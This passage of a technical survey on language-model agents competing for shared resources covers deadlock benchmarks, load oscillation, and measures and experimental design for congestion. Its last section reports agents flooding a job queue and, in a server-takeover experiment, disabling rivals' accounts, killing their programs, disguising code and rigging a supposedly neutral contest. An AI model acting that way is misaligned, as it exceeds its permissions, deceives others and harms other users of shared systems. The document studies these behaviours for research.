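Turns also give every model the same number of moves. For example, two agents might claim ten free slots one at a time, with one agent needing 2 seconds per decision and the other 10. Each gets five slots if they alternate, but if they act whenever they are ready, the fast agent gets nine and all ten are gone after 18 seconds. An experimenter who compares models in real time therefore has to record response times or equalize them by delaying the faster model.

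### DPBench

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests agents on the dining philosophers problem with both simultaneous and sequential moves. In this problem, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1965, philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork and then wait for a neighbour to release the other, nobody can eat and the group is in deadlock.

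In DPBench, each philosopher is a separate copy of the same language model. At each step it can grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release what it holds, or wait. It sees the state of its two forks and its own meal count. A philosopher that holds both forks at the end of a step eats, and the program puts the forks back. Episodes last up to 30 steps. In simultaneous mode, all the philosophers choose before seeing what the others did. In sequential mode, they act in a fixed order, and each sees the result of the previous move.

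DPBench is a coded simulator: its forks and meals are only entries in a program.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari ran 20 or 30 episodes for each combination of model and mode, with five philosophers and no communication.

| Agent | Deadlock rate, simultaneous | Deadlock rate, sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 60.0% |
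| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 0% |
| Random legal moves | 13.3% | 0% |

Four of the five models did much worse when they had to choose at the same time. In that condition, no model deadlocked less often than a program that moved at random, although there were too few episodes to distinguish GPT-5.2's rate from the program's. Random moves help here because they differ between philosophers, whereas five copies of one model in identical positions tend to do the same thing.

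The standard prompt told every philosopher to avoid deadlock, maximize the group's total meals and distribute them fairly, so selfishness doesn't explain the result. The agents failed because they acted alike without seeing one another's moves.

Claude's 60% in sequential mode reflects a different kind of failure. Its philosophers chose to wait about 36% of the time, compared with 11% for Gemini's, and many episodes were in a standoff when the steps ran out. The 30-step limit may be partly responsible. Hasan and BusiReddyGari describe a sequential step both as a full round of the table and as a single philosopher's move. If it is a single move, each philosopher gets only six turns, and a cautious group could reach the limit before anyone eats.

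A deadlock rate is also a poor guide to how many meals the group ate. In sequential mode, Gemini never deadlocked, but the whole table averaged only 1.7 meals per 30-step episode (0.057 a step), compared with 2.3 for Claude. In simultaneous mode, the benchmark records a deadlock as soon as all the forks are taken and nobody has two, even though any philosopher could still release a fork on the next move.

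Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the conditions for Gemini, the model with the most deadlocks. A prompt telling even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left cut the deadlock rate from 90% to 0%. A prompt telling them to sometimes wait a turn or two before grabbing a fork also cut it to 0%, but the group ate only 0.275 meals a step, compared with 0.733 with the fixed order. Asking each philosopher to predict its neighbours' moves reduced the rate to 5%. With ten philosophers instead of five, the rate was 10%. Letting the agents remember the previous three or five steps made no detectable difference.

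In DPBench, one round of messages before each move barely helped, with deadlock at 86.7%, while three rounds eliminated it. This remedy may not work in a running system. DPBench agents can't take a fork until the discussion ends, but on a shared server another agent could take the resource while others were still negotiating. The three rounds also required four to five times as many model calls, and under real contention those calls might use up the quota the agents were trying to share.

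Simultaneous mode captures only some of what happens when agents act at their own pace. Agents must commit without seeing one another's moves, but each starts every step with an up-to-date view. When two philosophers reach for the same fork, the lower-numbered one gets it, so a faster model has no advantage. The models all date from 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for newer ones. The more durable finding is that changing only the timing took the same model from nearly always failing to never failing.

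### Two servers and old information

The effect of old information is easiest to see when there is no deadlock and agents can choose any option but don't know how crowded it will be. Suppose 100 agents use two equally fast servers, with 40 on server A and 60 on server B. Each agent wants the less busy server.

If the agents take turns and always see the current numbers, ten move from B to A and then nobody has a reason to move. If they all decide at once, everyone goes to A because it looked less busy, and the split becomes 100 to 0. In the next round, everyone sees that B is empty and moves there, and they keep switching back and forth indefinitely.

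If only a tenth of the agents on the busier server move in each round, six leave B in the first round, which makes the split 46 and 54. About five leave in the second, which makes it 51 and 49. After that, the split stays close to even, alternating between those two values.

Moving slowly is enough only if the information is fairly recent. In the table's last column, a tenth of the agents on one server still move each round, but they leave the server that was busier three rounds earlier.

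| Round | All move | A tenth move | A tenth move, on information three rounds old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 / 60 | 40 / 60 | 40 / 60 |
| 1 | 100 / 0 | 46 / 54 | 46 / 54 |
| 2 | 0 / 100 | 51 / 49 | 51 / 49 |
| 3 | 100 / 0 | 46 / 54 | 56 / 44 |
| 4 | 0 / 100 | 51 / 49 | 60 / 40 |
| 5 | 100 / 0 | 46 / 54 | 64 / 36 |
| 8 | 0 / 100 | 51 / 49 | 47 / 53 |
| 11 | 100 / 0 | 46 / 54 | 34 / 66 |

With old information, the agents pass the even split in round 2 and keep moving away from B, because they still see it as the busier server. By round 5 the imbalance is larger than at the start, and by round 11 it is even larger, in the opposite direction.

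In *Efficiency through disinformation*, Metzler, Klein and Bar-Yam calculated the size of these swings for two servers with queues. In their model, clients always send the next request to the server whose queue was shorter in the latest report. If each server handles one request a second and the report is five seconds old, each queue in turn becomes 10 requests longer than the other, in a cycle that repeats every 20 seconds. Doubling the delay doubles the size and period of the swings. The number of clients makes no difference unless the swings get so large that one queue empties. That server then sits idle for part of each cycle while requests pile up at the other.

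In this model, a delay between reading the report and reaching the server has the same effect as an older report. A language model's reasoning time would add to that delay. If agents read an up-to-date report and then think for 20 seconds, the queues would differ by up to 40 requests, provided there are enough agents to keep both servers busy.

Metzler and colleagues suggest reducing the swings in load by having the servers give some clients false information. If 20% of clients are told that the wrong server is less busy, the swings shrink by 40%. Refusing a quarter of requests at random, which sends those clients to the other server, has the same effect. Too much false information leaves the system unable to adapt. For instance, if a quarter of the clients always use server A, the others can compensate only if no more than about a third of them are misinformed. A rate limiter that refuses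 requests at random may therefore steady the load in a testbed, and an experimenter could mistake the result for restraint by the agents.

### Stability, oscillation and chaos

*The Behavior of Computational Ecologies* (Huberman and Hogg, 1988), a chapter of *The Ecology of Computation*, sets out a more general theory. In it, agents choose between resources using uncertain and outdated information, and reconsider at random moments instead of in rounds. *Dynamics of Computational Ecosystems* (Kephart, Hogg and Huberman, 1989) compares the theory with simulations. Billard (2013) reports in *Learning in Multi-Level Stochastic Games with Delayed Information* that the simulations agreed with the theory.

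Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, give the equation for two resources:

df/dt = −α(f − ρ)

Here f is the share of agents using the first resource, and α is how often each agent reconsiders. The last term, ρ, is the probability that an agent reconsidering now would pick the first resource. If ρ is higher than f, the share rises, and if it is lower, the share falls. The probability depends on how much better the first resource looks:

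ρ = ½[1 + erf((G₁ − G₂) / 2σ)]

G₁ and G₂ are the payoffs from the two resources, which change with the number of agents using each. The function erf is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, and σ measures how uncertain the agents are about the payoffs. Nearly all agents who reconsider choose the better resource when σ is small, but they choose either resource with nearly equal probability when σ is large. To add a delay τ, one calculates the payoffs from f at time t − τ.

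With no delay and no uncertainty, agents that compete for the two resources settle where both pay the same, so nobody gains by switching. Uncertainty pulls the division toward half and half. Delay can make the settled state unstable, depending on how strongly agents react to crowding. Let k be the number of percentage points by which ρ falls when the first resource becomes one point more crowded. Standard stability analysis of the equation gives two cases:

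- If k is less than 1, small disturbances die out however old the information is.
- If k is greater than 1, they die out only if the delay is shorter than arccos(−1/k) / (α√(k² − 1)). With a longer delay, the system oscillates persistently.

Youssefmir and Huberman use an example in which the first resource gets better until about two-thirds of the agents use it and then gets worse (G₁ = 4 + 7f − 5.333f²). The second gets steadily worse with use (G₂ = 7 − 3(1 − f)). With σ at 0.25, the settled state has about 70% of agents on the first resource, and k is about 3.4. The settled state is then stable only for delays up to 0.57/α, or just over half the average time between an agent's decisions. If σ is 1, k falls to about 0.7 and the settled state is stable at any delay, while the average payoff drops only slightly, from about 6.23 to 6.13.

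At longer delays, the swings can become chaotic, meaning they never repeat and a tiny difference at the start leads to a completely different course. The equation has no simple threshold for chaos, but Billard shows the usual progression in a related model of two learning agents. In one game, oscillations died out at a delay of 100 time steps and persisted at 150. In another, chaos began to appear at very long delays.

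A few irregular runs of a testbed with ten agents would not be enough to tell chaos from noise. *Beliefs and Cooperation* describes a related model in which a group of only ten agents swings irregularly because chance events mix with the regular oscillation.

### Diversity and its limits

Under this theory, copies of the same language model with the same prompt are a bad case because they are likely to read the same load report in the same way, which corresponds to a small σ and a strong reaction to crowding. Mixing different models, or giving agents reports of different ages, should make them less likely to move together. *Be Patient and Tolerate Imprecision* (Rustogi and Singh, 1999) likewise identifies the agents' inertia and the required precision of coordination as the two factors that control how well they coordinate.

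Diversity can also arise by itself. *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991) shows that a reward system that leads more agents to adopt successful strategies can turn chaos into a stable state. Youssefmir and Huberman gave agents 100 strategies that differed in the age of the information they used, from 5 to 45 time units. Almost all the agents began with the most recent information, but even a delay of 5 was far above the safe limit, so the load swung wildly at first. As agents switched to more successful strategies, they spread across many delays and the load settled down.

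The load did not stay steady in simulations with 5,000 agents. The agents kept trying new strategies even when the load was steady, and occasionally the mix of strategies drifted into one that could not keep it stable. The load then swung sharply until it settled again. When agents switched strategies faster, these bursts were shorter but more frequent. A ten-minute testbed run could easily fall between two bursts and make the system look stable.

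Agents that act in their own time are also not guaranteed, in general, to settle. *Distributed Computing with Adaptive Heuristics* (2009) proves this for a large class of simple rules for adapting to others, even when every machine and connection works perfectly. *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing* (Jaggard, Schapira and colleagues, 2015) applies a similar result to congestion control and internet routing, among other problems.

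Language-model agents need not follow any of these simple rules. An agent on server B might reason that everyone else will rush to A, so it should stay. If all 60 agents on B reason this way, nobody moves and the split remains 40 and 60. If half of them do, the other 30 move and the split becomes 70 and 30. The older models are still useful for comparison because they make testable predictions. Among agents that only follow the load report, doubling the total delay should roughly double the size and length of the swings. If the swings among language-model agents grow much less than that, the experimenter has reason to look for anticipation in the agents' reasoning and random waits in the scaffold.

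## Measuring congestion and comparing a live run with its text version

A graph can show that the load on two servers swings back and forth. But an experimenter needs measures that apply to both the live run and a text version of the same problem to find out whether the swings did any harm, or whether agents would have done better in the text version.

### Goodput, delay, collapse and fairness

Goodput is useful work completed per unit of time, excluding rejected, repeated and abandoned requests. In the token-bucket example, ten agents got 30 requests through in 20 seconds, so goodput was 1.5 requests a second whether they sent 80 requests or 240.

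Completion time is a poor substitute for goodput. *HiveMind* (2026) describes tests of a scheduler for agents that share a model API, using scripted agents and a mock server. In runs with ten or more agents, 72% to 100% of the agents failed without the scheduler, compared with 0% to 18% with it. The groups without the scheduler finished sooner because most of their agents had failed early. Counting accepted requests can also mislead, since an agent may receive a search result after it has given up on the search. If the agents have jobs to do, counting finished jobs is safer.

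Tail delay is the delay that only the slowest requests exceed, usually the slowest 5% or 1%. If 90 requests take one second and ten take a minute, the median is one second and the mean is 6.9 seconds, but the 95th percentile is 60 seconds. Measuring tail delay reliably takes many requests, because a run with 120 has only one or two beyond the 99th percentile.

Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, warns of coordinated omission, in which a test program stops sending requests while the system is stalled and so omits the long delays those requests would have had. Language-model agents do this because they wait for each answer before continuing. Suppose an agent normally sends a request every five seconds, and the service freezes for a minute. The agent sends one request and logs a single delay of 60 seconds. Had it kept to its schedule, it would have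 logged twelve delays, from 60 seconds down to 5. The standard remedy is to measure from when each request should have gone out. That works for scripts, but a model's next request often depends on the last answer, so it has no schedule to measure against. Measuring the time from receiving a job to finishing it avoids the problem.

Measuring time to collapse requires a definition of collapse that is fixed before the first run. For example, a run could count as collapsed when goodput stays below half the measured capacity for a full minute while jobs are still waiting. The requirement that jobs be waiting matters because goodput also falls when the work runs out. Many runs will never collapse, and averaging only those that do is misleading. The share of runs that have not yet collapsed at each minute takes every run into account. If four runs out of ten collapse after 5, 8, 12 and 15 minutes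 and six last the full half-hour, an average of ten minutes leaves out those six.

For fairness, the usual measure is an index that Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984) proposed in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination*. If n agents receive amounts x₁ to xₙ, the index is

J = (Σx)² / (n · Σx²)

If five agents get 10 units each and five get 2, the amounts add up to 60 and their squares to 520, so Jain's index is J = 60² / (10 × 520), or about 0.69. The index is 1 when all n agents get the same amount and 1/n when one agent gets everything. If k agents share the resource equally and the rest get nothing, it is k/n, so a score of 0.3 is as unequal as a split in which three of ten agents get equal shares and the other seven get nothing.

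Jain and colleagues don't fix which quantity should be equal across agents, and the choice can reverse the result. In the earlier quota example, one agent sends 24 requests and nine send 4 each. If x is the number of requests served, J is 0.5 when every request is served. A quota of 6 raises J to 0.98, even though it leaves 18 of the busy agent's requests unserved. If x is instead the fraction of each agent's requests that were served, which Jain and colleagues also list as an option, J is 1 with full service and 0.94 with the quota. The fraction is the better choice when agents have different amounts of work.

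### A congestion game in full

A small game shows how these measures relate to the price of anarchy. Ten agents share a service, and each chooses a request rate x between 0 and 12 a minute, for a total load of X. The service completes every request while X is at most 60. Beyond that, each extra request uses the capacity that one successful request would have needed, so goodput falls to 60 − (X − 60), or 120 − X. Each agent receives goodput in proportion to the requests it sent and tries to maximize the amount it receives.

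Total goodput is highest at 60, for instance when all ten agents send 6. If one agent raises its rate to 12, the load rises to 66 and total goodput falls to 54. That agent receives 12/66 of the goodput, or 9.8, while each of the other nine drops from 6 to 4.9.

Above a load of 60, an agent that sends x receives

x(120 − X)/X = 120x/X − x

Let S = X − x be what the others send, which the agent cannot change. The gain from a slightly higher rate is the derivative of that expression with respect to x:

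120S/X² − 1

In equilibrium this gain is zero, so 120(X − x) = X². If all ten agents send the same amount, X = 10x and the equation becomes 120 · 9x = 100x², which gives x = 10.8. The load is then 108, and goodput is 12.

No other equilibrium exists. The condition can be rewritten as x = X − X²/120. The right side is the same for every agent, so only equal rates can satisfy it. Checking the limits of 0 and 12 adds no further cases. At a load of 60 or less, some agent can always gain by sending more.

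| Each agent sends | Total load | Goodput | Each agent gets | One agent's gain per extra request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 60 | 6 | +0.80 |
| 8 | 80 | 40 | 4 | +0.35 |
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 2 | +0.08 |
| 10.8 | 108 | 12 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 12 | 120 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |

The price of anarchy is 60/12 = 5. Jain's index at the equilibrium is a perfect 1 because all ten agents do equally badly, so a fairness score means little without the goodput.

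If one agent tries to help by cutting its rate from 10.8 to 6, its own goodput falls from 1.2 to 0.98, while each of the other nine gains 0.56. With n agents and the same limits, total equilibrium goodput is 120/n for any n of 9 or more, so the price of anarchy is n/2, and twenty agents would waste 90% of the service. Kishor and Niyogi (2026) likewise prove in *On the Tragedy of the Commons in Heterogeneous Distributed Resource Allocation* that the price of anarchy can grow without limit in their model of selfish users choosing among unequal resources.

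Results of this kind depend heavily on the shape of the capacity curve. Suppose each agent also cared about the group, and valued a unit of total goodput at least 0.8 times as much as a unit of its own. Sending 6 would then be an equilibrium, because an extra request gains the agent 0.8 but lowers the group's total by 1, a loss the agent weighs at 0.8 or more. This works because goodput in this game has a sharp peak. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) analyzes a commons game in which total welfare rises and falls smoothly, and no amount of concern for the group leads players to the best outcome. At the top of a smooth curve, taking slightly more barely reduces the group's total, so any selfish motive is enough to make a player take more.

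### From the price of anarchy to an observed ratio

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed the measure in 1999, and Papadimitriou named it two years later, according to *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019). It is a property of a game rather than of an experiment, and its value depends on how welfare and equilibrium are defined, as Roughgarden and Tardos note in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria* (2007). The figure of 5 assumes that each agent picks one rate and keeps it. If the agents play repeatedly, threats to flood the service can sustain outcomes that are better or worse than 12. Roughgarden and Tardos also put the equilibrium value in the numerator, so they would report 0.2 for this game.

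A live run yields something more modest, an observed efficiency ratio:

best achievable goodput / observed goodput

If the ten agents complete 30 requests a minute and the best achievable rate is 60, the ratio is 2. The ratio is the same whether the agents hold back, with a load of 30 requests a minute, or flood the service, with a load of 90, because goodput is 30 in both cases. A report therefore has to give the load alongside the ratio.

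This ratio is not a price of anarchy, in part because the agents may not be in equilibrium. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* describes a case in which the experimenters could calculate both the best outcome and the equilibrium. In the last round of one test, nine agents chose between a simulated server that could complete six jobs and another that could complete two, so the best outcome was eight jobs. If all nine chose at random with the equilibrium probabilities, they would complete 7.29 jobs on average, a ratio of 1.10. After learning that the larger server worked again, nearly all the agents running four of the five models chose it and completed about six jobs, a ratio of 1.33. They fell short of the best outcome by about three times as many jobs as they would have at equilibrium. Selfishness did not cause the extra loss, since any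 one agent would have done better by choosing the other server, where its job was certain to be completed, than by accepting a two-in-three chance at the larger one.

An experimenter can check for equilibrium without solving the game by measuring regret, which is the difference between what an agent got and the most it could have got, given what the others did. Suppose all ten agents in the worked game send 9 and get 3 each. If one had sent 12 instead, it would have got 3.48, so each has a regret of 0.48 and the group is not in equilibrium. On a real service, the experimenter has to estimate what an agent could have got, for example by replaying the others' logged requests against the same server. In doing so, the experimenter assumes that the others would not have reacted to the agent's different choice.

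Another obstacle is that the agents' utilities are unknown. The best outcome in theory is what a planner who knew everyone's utilities could achieve (Princeton University, *Equilibria and algorithms*). The experimenter knows what the prompt asked for, but a model may act to finish a job well, finish it soon or save money, and these goals lead to different request rates. *Efficiency Guarantees from Data* (Hoy, Nekipelov and Syrgkanis, 2015) partly solves this problem for auctions by calculating a limit on the efficiency loss directly from bidding data, without first estimating each bidder's private valuation. No such limit is available for an agent whose requests are not bids, so the practical course is to score something observable, such as completed jobs, and call it goodput rather than welfare.

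The best achievable outcome also has to be estimated. In *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) compared the recorded journeys of Singapore students, who carried sensors to school, with the fastest trips that Google Directions offered. They could not determine the optimum itself, so they estimated a range for the ratio of actual to optimal travel time. The ratio was 1.11 using trip times in heavy traffic and 1.22 using those in light traffic. For students who went by car, it ranged from 1.40 to 1.94. The median regret among students with a faster neighbour was 4 minutes 40 seconds, but Monnot and colleagues note that a student with high regret may have preferred a cheaper or cooler route.

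Experimenters can set lower and upper bounds on a testbed's optimum in a similar way. They give the same workload to a central scheduler, an ordinary program that sees every waiting job and decides which request goes next. The optimum is at least as good as the scheduler's result, and the server's measured capacity sets the upper bound. If the agents complete 30 jobs a minute, the scheduler completes 48, and the server's measured capacity is 60, the true ratio of optimal to actual throughput lies between 1.6 and 2. A language model is a less reliable scheduler. *Worse Together* added a lead agent with no jobs of its own, told it to rank jobs by value, and found that it supplied the missing priorities except in the largest teams.

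Human experiments have long reported results this way. In common-pool games described by the teaching site EconPort, groups that were repeatedly allowed to talk achieved 40% to 80% of the maximum, or maximum-to-achieved ratios of 2.5 to 1.25.

Theoretical bounds on the price of anarchy may not apply to a curve fitted to measured delays. In routing games where delay rises linearly with load, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3, but this bound assumes that delay at zero load is not negative. A line fitted to data can easily break this assumption even if every delay in the observed range is positive. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) proves that the price of anarchy then has no upper limit, even with two agents who have two options each.

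### The matched comparison

An experimenter can use these measures to test whether a text version predicts what happens on a working system. A matched comparison runs the same allocation problem at all four levels of realism, from a game described in text to a live resource, and keeps the model, goal, capacity and information the same at each level.

Agents in the text version should be trying to finish the same jobs by the same deadline as agents in the live run, not to maximize points, so that the goal stays constant. The vocabulary should match too, because if the text version is about fishing and the live run is about API requests, the experimenter cannot separate the effect of real contention from the effect of the story. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) describes three text games that share one decision structure but tell different stories, including a corporate IT problem and a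 detective mystery, so that any difference in behaviour must come from the story.

Information is harder to match, because the text version has to state the limit and the number of agents. The simplest solution is to state both in the prompts of every arm. The experimenter can test the effect of leaving them out separately, within the simulator.

The experimenter measures the live service's capacity before and after each run by recording how much work it completes under a steady scripted load, then sets the other arms to the same capacity.

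Even after this matching, the four arms still differ in several ways. Moving from the described game to the simulator typically adds tools, repeated decisions and feedback. Any of these could cause a change in behaviour, so each needs an intermediate arm.

| Arm | What it adds to the arm above |
|---|---|
| Described game, one decision | (starting point) |
| Described game, many rounds | Repetition, and a report of results after each round |
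| Coded simulator, in turns | Agents call a tool instead of naming a number |
| Coded simulator, in real time | Agents act as soon as they are ready |
| Emulated resource, steady capacity | Requests do work that the agents' jobs need |
| Emulated resource, replayed load | Capacity varies as it did in a recording of the live service |
| Live resource | The experimenter no longer controls the outside load |

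The step from naming a number to calling a tool should have its own experimental arm because models can correctly predict the turn-taking solution to a coordination game and then fail to follow it when they act. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the knowing-doing gap.

In the two-server experiment, under one of the instructions tested, agents rarely tried the recovered server when they read a compact status report, but often did when they read a longer one with the same capacity figures. The longer report differed in several ways, including separate timestamps for each server, repeated figures and an empty list of confirmations. The experimenters also tested four intermediate layouts, which helped explain the result. The timestamps alone raised the share of agents trying the server by 91.7 percentage points for GPT-6 Luna and 70.8 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

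Changing one feature at a time can still miss effects that appear only when two features are combined, as Krishnamachari notes of one-at-a-time designs in general. For example, acting in real time may do no harm until requests also vary in how long they take. Running every combination is worthwhile for the two or three features that seem most likely to interact.

The arms can also differ by accident. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) describes a testbed in which an agent configures a computer network through interfaces at several levels of abstraction, with the request, model and observation held constant. The experimenters' account with the model provider limited the number of parallel runs. In a congestion experiment, such a limit would make agents compete for model calls in every arm, including the described game, where nothing is supposed to run out. Time limits can cause similar problems. In the negotiation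 tournament of *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 reached a deal in only 2.5% of cases, while every other language model in the comparison reached one in at least 38%. Its replies took about 92 seconds on average, and the limit was 90. The experimenters rightly attributed the low rate to their hardware rather than to the model's bargaining.

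### Scripted agents

Every arm that runs programs should also be run with simple scripted agents in place of the models. A script behaves the same way everywhere, so if ten scripts that each send 6 requests a minute complete a total of 60 a minute in the simulator but 52 on the emulated server, the two environments do not match. A similar gap between groups of models would then not be evidence that the models behaved differently.

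Scripts also show how much of a result comes from the game itself. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) uses rule-based agents for this purpose, in the same environment and from the same starting conditions as its language-model agents. In the worked game, scripts that always send 12 complete nothing. Scripts that pick a new rate at random between 0 and 12 each minute complete about 51 requests on average, because their choices largely cancel out. Language-model agents that completed 45 would do nearly four times as well as the equilibrium predicts, but worse than the random scripts. Another useful script would halve its rate after a refusal and then slowly raise it, much as ordinary network software does.

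Such baselines can be strong. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* compared language models with fixed rivals in a tournament and reported 42 significant losses for the language models, 4 significant wins and 8 inconclusive results.

### Why a run counts once

Ten runs with ten agents each produce a hundred individual results but only ten independent observations. If one agent floods the service early, the other nine all score poorly in that run for the same reason. Treating their scores as independent is a mistake that Krishnamachari calls pseudoreplication, giving the example of a network simulation with a million packets in a single run, which is still a sample of one. To avoid this, researchers can reduce each run to one value, such as its mean goodput or whether it collapsed, and compare those values.

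The size of the error depends on how strongly the results of agents in the same run are correlated. With ten agents per run and a correlation of 0.5, the hundred results are equivalent to about 18 independent ones, by a standard formula: 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5). At a correlation of 1, they are equivalent to ten, one per run.

Conversation can also make agents more alike or move them away from their starting point. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) gave eight copies of a Qwen3 model private briefs about a budget decision and let them talk in pairs for 30 rounds. Each copy filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire, unrelated to budgets, before and after the conversations. In both scenarios tested, copies that talked shifted about 0.18 points more per trait than copies that had the same briefs but did not talk. Although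 104 agents took part, each comparison is between eight runs with conversation and five without. In one scenario, all eight runs with conversation showed more drift than any of the five without. Only one of the 1,287 ways to divide 13 runs into groups of eight and five gives this result, hence the reported p-value of 0.0008.

Conversation may not be the main cause, however. Copies working alone that wrote as much text showed about three-quarters of the extra drift, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The case for counting runs does not depend on this finding, because agents on a congested server affect one another's results even if they never communicate.

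### How many runs

Suppose that groups of agents collapse in 30% of runs of the described game, and the experimenter wants to be able to detect a rate of 60% on the emulated resource. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For two collapse rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the number of runs needed in each arm is

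n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. With rates of 0.3 and 0.6, the numerator is about 3.77 and the denominator is 0.09, so n is about 42 runs per arm. Four arms then need 168 runs, and the seven arms in the table need 294. An exact test, which is safer with counts this small, needs a few more.

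Smaller differences take many more runs to detect, about 163 per arm for a rise from 30% to 45%. Comparing each of the four main arms with the next requires three tests, and keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% raises the original 42 runs per arm to about 57.

Many studies of interacting agents use far fewer runs than this. *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation of agents competing for the energy they need to stay active, used five runs per setting, and its authors warn of large variation between runs. With five runs per arm, even a difference between one collapse in one arm and four in the other would not be statistically significant. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) reports 30 runs of a simulated online forum with identical settings, which is closer to the number needed to compare collapse rates.

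The two arms don't need the same number of runs. The text version can easily be run thousands of times, which would give its collapse rate almost exactly, and about 20 runs of the live arm would then be enough to tell 60% from 30%. When both arms are simulated, however, easy replication creates a problem. *When is Enough Enough?* (2026) observes that simulations can produce so many repetitions that traditional tests find a difference statistically significant even when it is too small to matter.

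A continuous measure such as goodput usually requires fewer runs than a yes-or-no outcome, especially if the runs are paired. Two runs from different arms form a pair if they use the same jobs in the same order and take place close together in time. Krishnamachari approximates the number of pairs needed as n ≈ 8/(Δ/s)², where Δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. Detecting a change of 5 requests a minute when that standard deviation is 10 takes about 32 pairs.

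The order of the runs within each block should be random. In the two-server experiment, one model received the same prompt on different dates in October 2026 and was not told that one of the servers had recovered. The share of requests it sent to that server ranged from 27% to 52% between batches. If the text arm had run in one week and the live arm in the next, a shift of that size could have been mistaken for an effect of real contention.

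Some runs will fail, and experimenters need to set the rule for excluding them before they have any results. They can repeat a run that ends because their own machine lost power. But a run that ends because the shared server became overloaded is a collapse, which the testbed is meant to record, so it should stay in the data.

The live and text arms may differ even if the experiment finds no significant difference, because there may have been too few runs to detect one. To support a claim that they are the same, the experimenter has to decide in advance on the largest gap in either direction that would not matter, say 6 requests a minute. If the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −2 to +5, the text version is a good enough stand-in for the live one by that standard. If it runs from −9 to +4, which includes gaps larger than 6, the experiment has not settled the question.

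## What agents have done when sharing working systems

Very few published experiments make language-model agents compete for a real API quota, processor or network link. Systems researchers measure contention on real machines, but usually with agents that can't react to it. Choi and colleagues replayed recorded model responses, and the main tests of *HiveMind* used scripted agents. Researchers who study agents' choices tend to use real models but simulate the machine. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, five agents request computing power from a simulated server with a fixed budget in each of five rounds.

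Three experiments from the second half of 2026 come closer. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two, one about job queues and one about a server that three agents try to take over. In the third, *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI models trained new models on a shared cluster of graphics processors (GPUs).

| Experiment | Shared resource | Allocator | Agents | Goals | Runs |
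|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job queues | A system with limited bandwidth | The system accepts or refuses each job | Number and model version not reported | Each agent has its own jobs | Not reported; figures for one run |
| Server takeover | One server that can run only one version of a program | None; agents have administrator access | Three copies of one Claude model | Incompatible | 120 for each model |
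| GPU cluster | 64 GPUs | A scheduler with quotas | Ten, each a different model | Each agent trains its own model | One of six days, then a three-day second stage |

### Job queues

In the job-queue experiment, the agents had no other way to coordinate and soon flooded the system. They set up background programs that submitted their jobs 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests.

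One such program would need about 22 hours to send 2.4 million requests, and ten would need a little over two hours. A model decided once to start a program, which then kept sending requests without further decisions from the model. The cause was therefore the model's choice and not a retry rule in the scaffold, although a log of the model's tool calls might contain only a few lines about it.

The number of requests isn't enough to determine how much work the flood prevented. If the system could handle only about 117 jobs in that time, the flood wasted requests but didn't reduce the number of jobs completed. Anthropic doesn't give the system's capacity, so readers can't calculate an efficiency ratio.

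It is also unclear why the agents flooded the system. Flooding was probably the selfish choice, because an agent that asked less often would have lost its place to faster ones. Anthropic instead treats the flood as a failure of conformity, in which copies of one model in the same position all do the same thing. Testing a group of different models could help separate these explanations, because if the incentive is to blame, they should flood the system just as badly. Anthropic suggests that a forum where agents agree on rules might help, but reports no job-queue results with one.

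### Three agents and one server

In the takeover experiment, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language and deploy it. They shared a server, and none knew at first that the others existed. Whenever one agent installed its version, it displaced another's. Each run lasted four hours.

Agents running on every model tested soon treated the other agents' interference as deliberate and turned to sabotage. They disabled one another's accounts, ran loops that killed competing programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's. In many runs, one agent won by revoking the others' access.

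The outcome depended heavily on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Some Mythos truces came only after one agent had locked the others out and then relented, so the outcomes understate the fighting. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents devised a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers gave up their instructions. The agent working in Rust, a fast language, had looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

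Because the models faced the same situation, these differences are good evidence that the model affects behavior. But at most one agent could carry out its instructions, even if the agents took turns. The experiment therefore tests how agents handle contradictory orders, and gives little evidence of how much of a divisible resource they would leave for others. Anthropic reports no comparison group with compatible goals.

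### Ten models on one cluster

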